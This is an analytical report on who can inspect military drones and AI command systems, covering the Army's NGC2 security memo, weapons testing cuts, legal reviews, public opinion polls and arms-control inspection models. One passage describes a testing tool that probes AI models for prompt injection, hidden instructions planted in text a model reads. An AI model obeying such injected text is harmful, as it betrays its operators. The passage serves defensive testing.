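In the constructed case, the sensor drone could sign the capture time together with the photograph, and the strike drone could reject any target whose photograph was more than ten minutes old on arrival. This check would reject the farmyard photograph, which was twelve minutes old, but accept one that was two minutes old at assignment if the flight took five minutes. Firm C could add the check without seeing the other firms' code, though the drone would sometimes turn away from a launcher that had never moved.

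## What buyers, testers and legislators can inspect

An armed force can give an integrator only the access it has itself. Armed forces buy most of their drones and command software from private companies. They can inspect what the companies hand over and learn more by testing. Auditors, lawyers and legislators mostly see what the forces pass on to them.

### The Army's command network

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is a US Army network that combines data from soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. In 2025 the Army gave a team led by Anduril $99.6 million over 11 months to build a prototype for one division, according to the Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award*. The team included the data-analysis company Palantir. Anduril said the prototype was working in a battlefield test eight weeks after the award.

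On September 5, 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, a chief technology officer at Army headquarters, wrote a memo that called for treating the prototype as "very high risk". "We cannot verify that the software itself is secure," he wrote, according to *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, a Reuters report republished by BNN Bloomberg. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or job, and the system did not log what users did. It also hosted other companies' applications that the Army had not checked. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had over 200 flaws that still needed to be assessed.

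Those large counts may exaggerate the danger, because scanning software often reports flaws that an attacker could never reach. But until someone sorts the flaws, the Army doesn't know which ones matter. Chiulli also described "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight" (Pomerleau, *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*).

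Encryption and sealed computers protect a system from the enemy, but they can also block its owner's view. In NGC2, the Army's poor view of its own network protected nobody and was a security weakness. An intruder with one stolen login could have read everything, and without a log the Army would have had little chance of noticing the intruder or working out later what had been taken. A log that only the Army's own security staff could read would have made the network safer without revealing anything useful to an enemy.

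Anduril called the report about the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the problems as part of normal development. Palantir said its platform had no known vulnerabilities. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process for sorting and reducing such risks. Collins (2025) reported that by early October the Army said it had resolved them.

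All of these replies could be true. Chiulli was describing an early prototype, and Palantir's product could be sound even if the network around it let every user see everything. But the replies came from the companies that built the system and the army that bought it, and included no test results that an outsider could check.

Officials quoted in Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* said the Army had a much better view of the network by August 2026. NGC2 had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Officials said each application goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it, and security teams continue to scan it afterwards. In a recent test, monitoring software detected an application behaving oddly and isolated it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it.

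Access controls burden soldiers too. An earlier version of the tablet software made them type long passwords repeatedly while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders pushed the vendors to replace this with a single login and further checks in the background. If those checks are weak, an enemy who picks up an unlocked tablet could learn a great deal.

In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead NGC2's common data layer, which supplies information to the applications. DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* reports that Anduril's Lattice software will be the backbone of the network. The Navy's drone boats were also using Lattice when they idled in May 2025. In July about 10,000 soldiers tried out new technology, mainly NGC2, in the Mojave Desert. The Army then said it would extend the network beyond the two divisions that had been testing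 it, although DefenseScoop (2026) reports that some of it may go no further.

GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) reports that Army evaluators found progress in every layer of the system after a test in January and February, but left a review of its vulnerabilities to later tests. The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) describes a May exercise that included cyber and electronic attacks, but does not give the results.

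GAO looked mainly at schedule and cost. It found that the Army had no schedule showing which units would receive NGC2 after fiscal 2027, and no lifetime cost estimate for the network, which could need billions of dollars a year. The Pentagon accepted both criticisms and said the Army now had a schedule to 2032 and was checking a cost estimate (Edwards, 2026, *GAO Offers Recommendations for Army’s Battlefield Network Modernization Effort*).

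### What the contract lets the buyer see

Technical data are the drawings, specifications and manuals that engineers need to repair or change a system. Under the Pentagon's usual rules, its rights to them depend on who paid for the development:

- If the government paid for everything, it can use the data as it likes and give them to anyone.
- If the company paid, the government can use the data itself but generally can't show them to a rival firm.
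- If both paid, the government can usually share the data with other firms, but at first only for government work.

Commercial software often comes with little more than an ordinary customer's licence. Anduril pays for much of its own development. This spares the government some of the initial cost and risk, but leaves it with weaker rights to inspect the product or hire someone else to do so.

The Army bought the NGC2 prototypes through agreements that fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, as GAO notes. The standard clauses on data rights don't apply automatically, so the Army has to negotiate for whatever it wants to see. It has the most leverage before it depends on one supplier's software.

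A right to data is also of little use if the contract never requires the manufacturer to deliver the data. The Air Force learned this with the F-35 fighter, whose manufacturer kept much of the data needed to maintain it. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, called the approach "acquisition malpractice" in 2023.

**Open interfaces.** An interface specification describes what messages one component sends to another and in what format. With it, the buyer can replace a component or put a monitor between two components to record their messages. US law requires major weapons programmes to use designs with such interfaces where practicable. The buyer can see from the recorded messages that the tasking software sent a drone north, but not why. Competing suppliers also need the specification, so a force should assume that an enemy will get it and should protect the messages with cryptographic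 keys.

**Component lists.** A software bill of materials lists the ready-made parts inside a program, with their versions. Its value became clear in December 2021, when researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool built into a vast number of products. Owners with component lists could check them for Log4j, while others had to search their systems or wait for suppliers to tell them. In 2024 the US Army announced that it would require such lists in most new software contracts.

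The buyer's security staff can use a component list to identify which known flaws to look for, but the list doesn't show unknown flaws or how the supplier's own code works. An enemy could also use it to look up known flaws, so it makes sense to keep the list confidential, though an enemy who captures a drone may be able to work out much of it anyway.

**Source code.** A buyer learns most about ordinary software by reading its source code, which suppliers guard as a trade secret. Some allow inspection only on their own premises. Britain tried this with civilian equipment from 2010, when the Chinese company Huawei opened a centre in England where security-cleared engineers could examine the code for its telecoms products. In 2018 the centre's oversight board said it could offer only limited assurance, partly because the engineers could not confirm that the code they had read was the code running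 in Britain's networks. They needed a repeatable build, in which converting the approved source code into a working program always produces exactly the same file as the one in the product.

Source code reveals much less about an AI model, so buyers also test it with difficult inputs. The U.S. Army's *CECOM ASIC hosts Summer 2026 System Security Engineering Forum* describes ARGUS, a tool that runs more than 1,000 tests for problems such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a language model reads. Testers can do this without the supplier's code, as long as they can see the model's answers.

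These tools help only buyers who ask for them. In 2021 GAO examined five weapons contracts and found that three had no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon signed them.

### Attacking the system on purpose

A red team shows a system's owner what an attacker could do in practice. In 2018, GAO reviewed years of such tests. Testers had used fairly simple tools to take control of weapon systems and had mostly gone unnoticed, according to a summary by the news site HSToday. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Another put a message on the operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. Testers of one system found that the programme had fixed only one of 20 flaws from an earlier assessment.

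Programme officials told GAO that their systems were secure and dismissed some of the test results as unrealistic. So giving the buyer more information is not enough if the people who receive it have reasons to disbelieve it. GAO could still tell Congress and the public how widespread the problem was, and because it didn't name the weapons, it gave an enemy little help in choosing a target.

A red team usually reports to the programme that hired it, and its detailed findings are often secret. Armed forces can also invite outsiders to look for flaws. In 2016 the Pentagon offered rewards for finding flaws in some of its public websites, and more than 1,400 people registered. They found 138 valid flaws, for which the Pentagon paid about $75,000. It then set up a permanent channel where anyone who follows its rules can report flaws in its public systems without fear of prosecution.

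Letting outsiders test weapons is harder, but the US Air Force has tried it. In 2019 it gave seven vetted hackers access to a device that collects video and sensor data from the F-15 fighter. The *Washington Post* reported that in two days they found serious flaws, including some that the Air Force had tried to fix after the same group tested the system months earlier. This time the hackers had physical access to the device, which they had lacked in the earlier test. Testers need at least that much access to a drone that an enemy may capture.

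Contractors also have to report certain computer break-ins to the Pentagon. Its cyber crime centre, DC3, runs the office that receives reports about contractors' unclassified networks. The Pentagon can learn from these reports that an enemy may have stolen a drone's design files, but not whether the drone is secure.

### The Pentagon's test office

The Pentagon's office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) independently judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over poorly tested weapons, including the M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam. It reports to both the defence secretary and Congress, so legislators don't have to rely on the officers who run the programmes.

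On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff. Its authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, according to a letter to Hegseth from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), which cites GAO. Some posts were later restored, and the figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 45 in January 2026. By then the cyber team, cut from ten to five, had recovered to nine, but the land-warfare team, cut from 19 to four, had recovered only to five.

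The office also reduced the number of programmes it oversees from 265 to 173, partly by merging entries on its list. Even so, by January it had nearly four programmes for each post, compared with about two before the cuts. Officers told GAO that they now had more programmes to cover, or programmes in fields they didn't know. They thought weapons with undocumented shortfalls were now more likely to reach troops. GAO noted that the reorganisation had also streamlined some processes.

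Oversight can stop for mundane reasons. When the Pentagon halted a support contract, officers lost access to test data for about two months because the contractor managed the database. They also lost some of their secure workspaces, and even officers with the necessary clearances can't read secret test reports outside such spaces.

In February 2026 the Pentagon's test office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 projects in the middle tier of acquisition, a fast route for building prototypes or fielding equipment within five years. Its officers told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid some testing, but GAO did not report that any service had chosen it for that reason.

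Even on programmes that DOT&E oversees, testers may be unable to examine everything. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rates testing as adequate for 16 of 26 systems, partly adequate for six and inadequate for four. The limitations it lists include networks and subsystems that testers were not allowed to attack, so a drone could do well in a cyber test because its weakest part was excluded. In ten of 28 system reports, DOT&E had too little data for a full assessment.

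The office judged the survivability of 12 systems and found six survivable, two partly survivable and four not. The main reason for the poor ratings was vulnerability to cyber attack. Over the previous nine years it had rated 30 percent of systems survivable, but 12 systems are too few to show that survivability has improved.

Legislators can learn from these counts that weapons often fail cyber tests, but an enemy can learn almost nothing about how to break into one. People with clearances can read more detailed findings in the office's classified reports. In the summer of 2026 the office removed its unclassified reports from public view, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), but it still has to send them to Congress.

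### Lawyers and legislators

Before a state uses a new weapon, its lawyers should check whether the weapon can be used in compliance with the laws of war. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined it to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but it reviews new weapons under its own policy.

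The lawyers might need to know a simple shell's accuracy and the effects of its explosion. For a drone that selects targets, they also need to know how often it mistakes a farm truck for a missile launcher, and whether that rate changes at night or in snow, which an overall average would not show. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) reports that the algorithms in Maven, a Pentagon targeting system, correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time in good weather but only 30 percent in snow.

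Article 36 does not require states to publish their reviews, and most don't. Reviewers can therefore see secret test data, but outsiders usually can't tell what data the reviewers saw, what limits they set or whether they reviewed the weapon again after a software update.

Legislators have more power but often less expertise. Members of Congress can receive classified briefings because of their office, while their aides need security clearances. For the most sensitive programmes, the defence secretary can restrict some details to the senior members of the defence committees. A member who attends a briefing without an engineer may not know what to ask, and the officials giving it choose what to present.

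Congress's strongest tool is its control over funding. The defence policy act for fiscal 2026 withholds half of the funds for NGC2 until the Army supplies more information about procurement, testing, integration and fielding, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Seek To Fence Off Half Of NGC2 Funding*. A 2024 law also requires the Pentagon to report to Congress every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

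Legislators may not receive information even when the law requires it. In a May 2026 letter, the Office of Senator Warren complained that the Pentagon had not provided an analysis, required by Congress, of how the cuts would affect the test office. The letter contained 26 numbered questions for Hegseth, including several requests for the studies behind the cuts. Judging those studies would take little technical knowledge, and releasing them would reveal no weapon's weaknesses.

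### Who the rules allow to look

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. In March 2026 the Brennan Center described the same basic arrangement, including the test of whether a weapon allows "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive also calls for realistic testing, and further testing when machine learning changes how a weapon behaves.

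The US-led Political Declaration of 2023, NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI and the British Ministry of Defence's rules on dependable AI (JSP 936) also call for systems that people can understand, but they differ on who should be able to understand them.

| Rule | People who should be able to understand or audit a system | Information promised to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Trained operators, "relevant personnel" and senior reviewers | The directive is public, but it does not require publication of individual reviews |
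| Political Declaration (2023) | Each state's "relevant defense personnel" | "Appropriate" information about how a state carries out the declaration |
| NATO principles (2021) | Not specified; NATO, its members or both may do the checking | None specified |
| Britain's JSP 936 (2024) | "Relevant individuals", with named senior officers responsible for AI | The main policy is public, but it does not require publication of individual assessments |

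The American and British rules are public, but they provide only for internal transparency. The Political Declaration adds a little external transparency, but it isn't binding, and each state decides what information is appropriate to release. NATO's wording leaves room for allies to inspect one another's systems but doesn't give them a right to do so.

None of the four rules on transparency gives legislators a right to inspect a system, so legislators have to rely on national law, such as the statutes behind GAO and the Pentagon's test office. A government can weaken those offices and still comply with all four rules.

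The rules also assume that defence personnel can inspect the systems they have bought. Chiulli was as well placed as anyone in the Army to inspect NGC2, but in September 2025 he could not verify its software. Permission to audit a system is of little use to officials if the supplier has withheld the code and the contract doesn't require its release.

### Keeping secrets from overseers

Armed forces have some reason to fear telling legislators too much. In June 1943 Andrew May, who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, returned from a tour of the Pacific and told reporters that American submarines were surviving because Japan set its depth charges to explode too near the surface. Newspapers printed the remark. Vice Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the submarines in the Pacific, believed that the Japanese then set their charges deeper, and he blamed May for the loss of ten submarines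 and 800 men. The remark's effect is uncertain, but an enemy could act on such a detail immediately.

The added risk depends on how many people already know a secret and on how discreet the new ones are. Suppose 2,000 people in a force and its suppliers know of a flaw, and each has one chance in 10,000 of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is

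$$1 - 0.9999^{2000} \approx 0.18.$$

Adding 20 overseers who are as discreet as the people who already know about a flaw raises the chance of a leak from 18.1 to 18.3 percent. If each overseer instead has a 1 in 100 chance of leaking, the total rises to about 33 percent. These probabilities are invented, and nobody has good figures for the real ones. But the calculation shows why a force might reasonably brief a few cleared specialists on a flaw and hesitate to brief a whole legislature.

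Many serious leaks come from inside the armed forces. Jack Teixeira, arrested in 2023 for posting secret US documents in an online chat group, was a computer technician in the Air National Guard. Someone also gave reporters Chiulli's internal Army memo. The published extracts described missing controls without explaining how to break in, and the Army said it had already dealt with the problems, so this leak probably gave an enemy little lasting help.

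Secrecy can also hide a weapon's flaws from people on the same side. In its 2018 review, GAO heard that if an enemy attacked a weapon system, the programme office responsible for it might not receive the details because they were classified. The engineers who could fix the weakness would then know less about it than the attacker.

Lockwood's submarines had suffered from this kind of secrecy too. They went to war in 1941 with the Mark 14 torpedo, whose new magnetic exploder was supposed to set it off beneath an enemy ship. The Navy considered the exploder so secret that it locked the manual in a safe instead of printing it. The Navy had also done very little live testing, partly because torpedoes were expensive.

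The torpedo ran about ten feet too deep, the magnetic exploder often went off early or not at all, and the backup exploder tended to jam on a direct hit. Each fault helped to hide the others. Crews reported repeated failures, and the Navy's weapons bureau blamed the crews. In June 1942 Lockwood had torpedoes fired through a fishing net to measure their depth, which showed that they ran too deep. The Navy did not finish correcting all three faults until the autumn of 1943.

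Before the war, a legislator could have asked how many live torpedoes the Navy had fired at real hulls. Lawmakers could have acted on the answer without learning how the exploder worked. May, however, did not need to know the depth at which Japanese depth charges exploded.

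## What the public is told and how it affects trust

To learn how well a military drone works, citizens depend on what officials announce and what reporters find out, because they can't attend the classified briefings that members of Congress can. People who say they trust the drone may mean that it works, that an enemy can't take it over, or that the government tells the truth about it. The same news can strengthen one of these beliefs and weaken another.

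If an air force blames a drone crash on a software bug, people have reason to doubt the drone's reliability but not necessarily its security. Blaming a hacker would give them reason to doubt its security, even if the drone had worked perfectly until the attack. An air force that wants its drones to look hard to hack therefore has a motive to call an attack a malfunction. People had reason to be cautious when American officials blamed a malfunction for the loss of the RQ-170, though that explanation may have been true.

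The table shows how different kinds of news might affect each belief. These are guesses, because researchers have hardly tested them on military systems.

| News | Belief that the drone works | Belief that an enemy can't take it over | Belief that the government is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials announce that engineers have hardened the drone | Little change | Stronger, except among people who had never thought about hacking and now start to worry | Little change unless independent testers support the claim |
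| Officials report an accident and trace it to a software bug | Weaker | Little change if the evidence rules out an attack | Stronger |
| Officials report a hack and explain the repair | Little change | Weaker at first, with some recovery after the repair | Stronger |
| Reporters reveal a hack that officials had denied | Weaker, because earlier assurances now look doubtful | Weaker | Much weaker |

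### What the polls ask

Most polls on military AI ask whether people approve of a kind of weapon, which is different from asking whether they trust it. Someone might trust a drone to hit the right truck and still think a machine should never decide to kill.

Public First, a British polling company, asked people in Germany, France, Britain, the United States and Canada about AI weapons in a survey for the news outlet Politico. The company questioned 10,300 people online, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's article *Politico*. Politis' *Western Publics Fear Global War Within Five Years* dates the survey to February 6–9, 2026. The share who thought their government should allow AI systems that make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield, even if those systems were less transparent, was highest in Germany, at 33 percent. The share who wanted humans to make such decisions ranged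 from 47 percent in Germany to 57 percent in Britain.

As Kommersant paraphrases it, the question combines autonomy with a lack of transparency, so the answers can't show how many people would accept an AI weapon if they could find out more about how it worked.

Small differences in wording also matter. Morning Consult polled 2,200 American adults on March 6–8, 2026, for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 75 percent agreed that decisions about lethal force "should involve meaningful human judgment, not be left entirely to artificial intelligence systems". But 29 percent agreed that AI weapons should sometimes be allowed to decide on their own when to take a life in war. Those shares total 104 percent, so at least 4 percent of respondents agreed with both. Some may have thought that a person who launches the weapon has already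 exercised enough judgment. Others may have been confused because the poll offered "agree" and "disagree" as answers to a yes-or-no question.

An earlier Morning Consult poll came closer to measuring trust. The company questioned 1,976 American adults on February 25, 2026, for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) reports that 75 percent said AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) adds that 49 percent supported researching AI-controlled weapons without deploying them, while 21 percent favoured deployment. Morning Consult also asked about the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over limits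 on military use, and news of that dispute may have influenced some answers.

The widest recent survey, reported in *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), covers nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States. In January 2026, the polling company Ipsos asked 9,000 people about six military uses of AI, which differed in whether they involved lethal force and how much a human controlled them. In every country, respondents supported fully autonomous lethal force the least.

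Across the six uses, belief that AI brings benefits predicted support more strongly than any other factor, including a general willingness to use military force. To the researchers' surprise, people who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people may regard a dangerous technology as one their country needs. The effect of news about a hacked drone on support is therefore hard to predict, because some people might want to ban such drones while others might want to pay for better ones.

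Older surveys are mainly useful as history. Duck of Minerva's *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (2013) describes a 2013 YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans in which 55 percent opposed autonomous weapons. Five years later, Brookings, an American think tank, found that 30 percent of US adult internet users wanted AI developed for warfare, rising to 45 percent if adversaries were already developing it. Officials still make the argument about adversaries. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that British defence officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets, and quotes one of them as saying that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop".

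Many people who answer these polls know little about the subject. In a September 2026 survey by the Institute for Global Affairs and YouGov, only 8 percent of Americans had heard "a lot" about the military's use of AI in the war with Iran, according to Mother Jones' *Killer AI is already here* (2026).

### Accidents, secrecy and hacking

Experiments can show what changes people's minds by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of the same story. In one, 999 Americans read about a commander who could send either a remote-controlled or an autonomous drone against insurgents. The versions differed in details such as the risk of hitting the wrong people. Attitudes depended considerably on whether people believed that the autonomous drone made more mistakes than the remote-controlled one. An honest accident report could matter a great deal to people who judge the drones by their mistakes,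 but a better safety record would not persuade those who object on principle.

*Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* (2026) warns against relying too much on such experiments. Nearly all participants have been American, and many of the stories involve "terrorist" targets, which may make people more willing to approve of the weapon.

Rachel Myrick's 2020 research on American foreign policy suggests that people care more about whether a secret operation succeeds than about the secrecy itself. Her experiments did not concern drones, but the finding may help explain why governments can keep a weapon secret for years without much protest and then face a great deal of it after one bad strike.

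Very little research has measured how a hack would affect public trust in a military system. None of the poll results above concerns hacking, and the experiment with 999 Americans looked at mistakes that no enemy had caused. The closest evidence comes from self-driving cars.

### A hacked car

For *The Effects of Cyber Readiness and Response on Human Trust* (2023), Marcinkiewicz, Zhang and Morgan showed British drivers an animated ride in a self-driving car. Before the ride, each driver read a review that rated the car's cyber security at 0.8, 3.3 or 4.8 stars out of five. The car then dealt safely with four stopped buses. At the fifth, the speedometer swung between 0 and 100 mph, warning lights flashed and an alarm sounded, although the car was still travelling at 30 mph. The drivers received a message that a cyber attack had caused the dashboard to malfunction. Finally, they read four statements,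 either all positive or all negative, about how the company had responded.

Trust in both the car and the company fell steeply after the attack, and trust in the car still depended on its security rating. Once people had read about the company's response, that response clearly affected their trust in both, and the rating no longer had a detectable effect on either.

The scores for trust in the company show this best. The scale ran from "Fully Agree" to "Fully Disagree", so lower scores evidently meant more trust. Companies that responded well to the attack scored 5.3 with a medium rating and 14.1 with a high one. Those that responded badly scored 45.7 with a low rating and 48.2 with a high one. Among companies that responded badly, then, the highest-rated was trusted no more than the lowest-rated. But each group had only nine usable participants, and Marcinkiewicz and colleagues say they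 need a larger sample before drawing firm conclusions.

*Understanding drivers' trust after software malfunctions and cyber intrusions* describes a driving-simulator study in which 38 people rode in a partly automated car that displayed a ransom demand at one point and silently stopped using its turn signals at another. Trust fell after both, but more after the ransom demand. The silent failure might well be more dangerous, since other drivers wouldn't know the car was about to turn. People's trust may therefore depend more on how alarming a failure looks than on how much harm it could do.

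Governments should be careful about applying these results to weapons. A passenger in a hacked car is in danger, while most citizens of a country that uses drones are far from where the drones fly. Passengers may blame the manufacturer, but after an attack on a military drone the public may blame the enemy and support the armed forces more strongly. The participants also received a clear, truthful account of what had happened. In a war, the government, the enemy and reporters may give different accounts, and the public may be unable to check any of them.

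Citizens have no star ratings for weapons either. The closest American equivalent was the unclassified reports of the Pentagon's test office, which are no longer public. A government's response to a hack would probably also affect trust more than its earlier claims about security, but this needs testing with a military example.

### Israel's limited disclosure

In November 2023, early in the war in Gaza, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) said on their website that a system called Habsora, or "the Gospel", helped them produce targets quickly, but revealed little about how it worked. At the end of the month, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an account by intelligence sources.

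In April 2024 the same outlets reported on another system, Lavender. Six unnamed intelligence officers told them that it scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that it had marked as many as 37,000. According to the officers, reviewers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person, although the army knew the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten.

The IDF replied that Lavender was simply a database that helped analysts compare intelligence sources, and that it did not use AI to identify terrorists. As Marijan notes, Israel has argued that no AI system selects targets without human involvement, but it has released little about how its systems work. That assurance did not satisfy people alarmed by the reports.

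An assurance that a person approves each target would be true whether the approval took 20 seconds or two days. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the US Senate a similar assurance in May 2026, saying that "AI is not making lethal decisions". The public cannot learn from either statement how often human reviewers reject the software's recommendations.

The IDF could have published that rejection rate, the minimum review time and the results of any audits without telling Hamas which phone calls or contacts raised a person's score. Outsiders would still have had to trust these figures unless someone independent had checked them, but they would have had something more specific to argue about. With so little official information, the reporters' figures became the public record. Mother Jones reports that an expert witness was still using the figure of 37,000 at a congressional hearing in September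 2026.

It is hard to say how much this limited disclosure reduced people's trust in Israel, or whose trust it reduced. In December 2023 the Israel Democracy Institute found that more than four in five Jewish Israelis trusted the army, while only about a quarter trusted the government. Those answers were about the whole war, not AI, but they show that people can trust an army far more than the government that commands it. Israeli polls did not include people in Gaza, who had the most at stake in how the system worked.

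### Planning what to release

Under planned disclosure, a government decides before anything goes wrong what it will publish and when. Policies are the easiest things to release. Eckert (2026) reported in *Autonome Waffen*, an investigation for the German outlet Correctiv, that Germany's government considers it possible in principle to use weapons without human involvement. Knowing that position would not help anyone jam a drone, so the government could have announced it and explained which weapons and situations it had in mind.

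Test summaries are more sensitive, and governments tend to publish only flattering numbers. In June 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, wrote that the AI model Grok had "enabled" US forces to strike 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. According to Mother Jones, he was helping to make the case for Elon Musk's data centres. The figure averages one target every 2.9 minutes, but many teams may have worked at the same time, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent checking each target. It also doesn't show how many of the targets were mistakes.

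After a serious crash, including a drone crash, the US Air Force normally carries out two investigations. A safety board looks for the cause to help prevent another crash, and it can promise witnesses confidentiality. A separate accident board writes a report that the Air Force can release. This lets engineers learn about mistakes that a mechanic might not admit publicly, while the public still gets an official account of the crash.

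Such records can reveal a pattern that single reports would not. In 2014 the *Washington Post* counted more than 400 major crashes of large US military drones since 2001. It used more than 50,000 pages of accident files and other records, many of which it had requested under freedom-of-information law. The findings reflected poorly on the drones' reliability, but readers could see what had gone wrong and how often.

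### More trust, or better reasons for it

Transparency does not always increase trust. In a 2013 experiment in the Netherlands and South Korea, Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues found that it had weak and sometimes negative effects on trust in civilian government. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures that people should aim to match their trust to how trustworthy a person or institution is.

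Suppose people rate their trust in each of two drones at 60 out of 100 because they know almost nothing about either. One is good and the other often misidentifies trucks. After the air force publishes honest test summaries, trust in the good drone rises to 70 and trust in the bad one falls to 30. Average trust has dropped from 60 to 50 even though people now have better reasons for what they believe, so a government that judged its openness by average trust would wrongly conclude that it had failed.

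Participants in the car experiment trusted a company more after reading good things about its response, although they could not check whether it had repaired anything. A defence ministry could probably gain trust in the same way without making its drones any harder to hack. The public can tell whether a repair is real only if someone outside the ministry has access to the evidence.

### Deterrence, morale and denial

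Publicly reporting a weakness can help an enemy even if the report contains no technical details. For example, an enemy might attack a base guarded by drones only if he thinks he has at least a 40 percent chance of getting past them. If he puts his chance at 30 percent, he will not attack. A report that the drones often fail could raise his estimate to 50 percent and lead him to attack.

Publication could also damage morale. Soldiers may hesitate to advance behind a drone they have read is unreliable, and their families may read the same story. The enemy can use the report in propaganda while publishing nothing about its own failures. This can all happen within days, whereas any gain in public trust would be slow and uncertain. These are good reasons not to publish a serious weakness that nobody has repaired.

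Security is a much weaker reason to deny that a weapon is failing than to stay silent about it. Soldiers often learn of the failure before the public does, as American submarine crews did with their faulty torpedoes, and an official who insists that the weapon works may lose their confidence as well as the public's. An enemy who jams drones every day has his own evidence of how well they work, so a denial may deceive only the people at home.

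A denial also becomes more dangerous the longer it has to last. Suppose that admitting a weakness does one unit of damage, and that being caught after denying it does $k$ units. If the chance of being caught is $q$, denial does less damage on average only when

$$qk < 1, \qquad k < \frac{1}{q}.$$

Take the invented figures used earlier, in which 2,000 people know about a flaw and each has one chance in 10,000 of leaking it in a given year. Over five years, the chance of at least one leak is

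$$1 - 0.9999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.63,$$

so denial would pay only if getting caught did less than about 1.6 times as much damage as an early admission. Over six months the chance of a leak is only about 10 percent. A force that can repair the flaw in six months could therefore reasonably say nothing until then and publish afterwards. If it stays silent without lying, a leak should also do less harm to its reputation for honesty.

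No experiment on a military system has measured whether an exposed denial damages trust more than an early admission, so the claim that it does relies on individual cases. One is the American drone strike in Kabul on August 29, 2021. Officials said it had stopped an imminent attack by Islamic State, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called it a "righteous strike". On September 10 the *New York Times* published evidence that the driver of the targeted car worked for an aid group. A week later the Pentagon admitted that the strike had killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

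Most of the outrage was surely about the deaths, and an early admission would not have prevented it. But the officials also gave people a reason to doubt the next announcement that a strike had killed only militants. They could have avoided that by saying on the first day that they did not yet know whom they had hit.

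## How states could check each other's autonomous weapons without exposing them

Foreign governments have even less reason than citizens to believe what a defence ministry announces. Suppose two rival states agree that a person must choose every target their armed drones strike. Each will want proof that the other is keeping the agreement, because drones that choose their own targets can react faster in battle. But inspectors who examine a drone closely enough to provide that proof may also learn how to jam it or hide from it.

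### Why inspections can prevent a deal

Rivals rarely agree not to arm, even though doing so could often save them money. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states often refuse to admit inspectors because inspectors would also see things that would help the other side in a war. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state could remove that fear by admitting inspectors.

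In their model, state A monitors state B, which may arm. In each period they divide something worth 1, such as influence over disputed territory. A either offers B a share or takes costly action, which could be an invasion, sanctions or its own arms build-up. B decides whether to admit inspectors, whether to accept the offer and whether to invest in new weapons. Investing costs $k$ and succeeds with probability $\lambda$. If it fails, A detects the attempt with probability $\tau$, which inspections increase. Both states value the next period at a fraction $\delta$ of the current one, so everything they can ever divide is worth $1/(1-\delta)$ today.

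Under a deal, B does not arm and A gives it a larger share in return. Both can gain, unlike the players in the game about announcing a defence, because they avoid the cost of weapons and conflict. A deal with inspections must meet two conditions.

**Transparency.** B must do at least as well by complying as by cheating in secret:

$$\delta[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]S \ge \delta\lambda(W_n - V_B) - k.$$

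Here $S$ is the value the deal saves, $W_n$ is what B would get from conflict with its new weapons, and $V_B$ is what B gets if A catches and punishes it. The left side is the largest reward A can offer, multiplied by the chance that cheating makes B lose that reward. The right side is what B can expect to gain by arming.

**Security.** The inspections must not make it too attractive for A to attack:

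$$1 + \delta W_A + \delta[\lambda W_n + (1-\lambda)V_0] - k \le \frac{1}{1-\delta}.$$

$W_A$ is what A could get from conflict while B is open to inspectors, and it increases as the inspectors learn more. $V_0$ is what B gets if it shuts them out and then fails to arm. The left side adds the current period's value to what each state could secure by abandoning the deal. If the sum exceeds what there is to divide, no division can satisfy both states.

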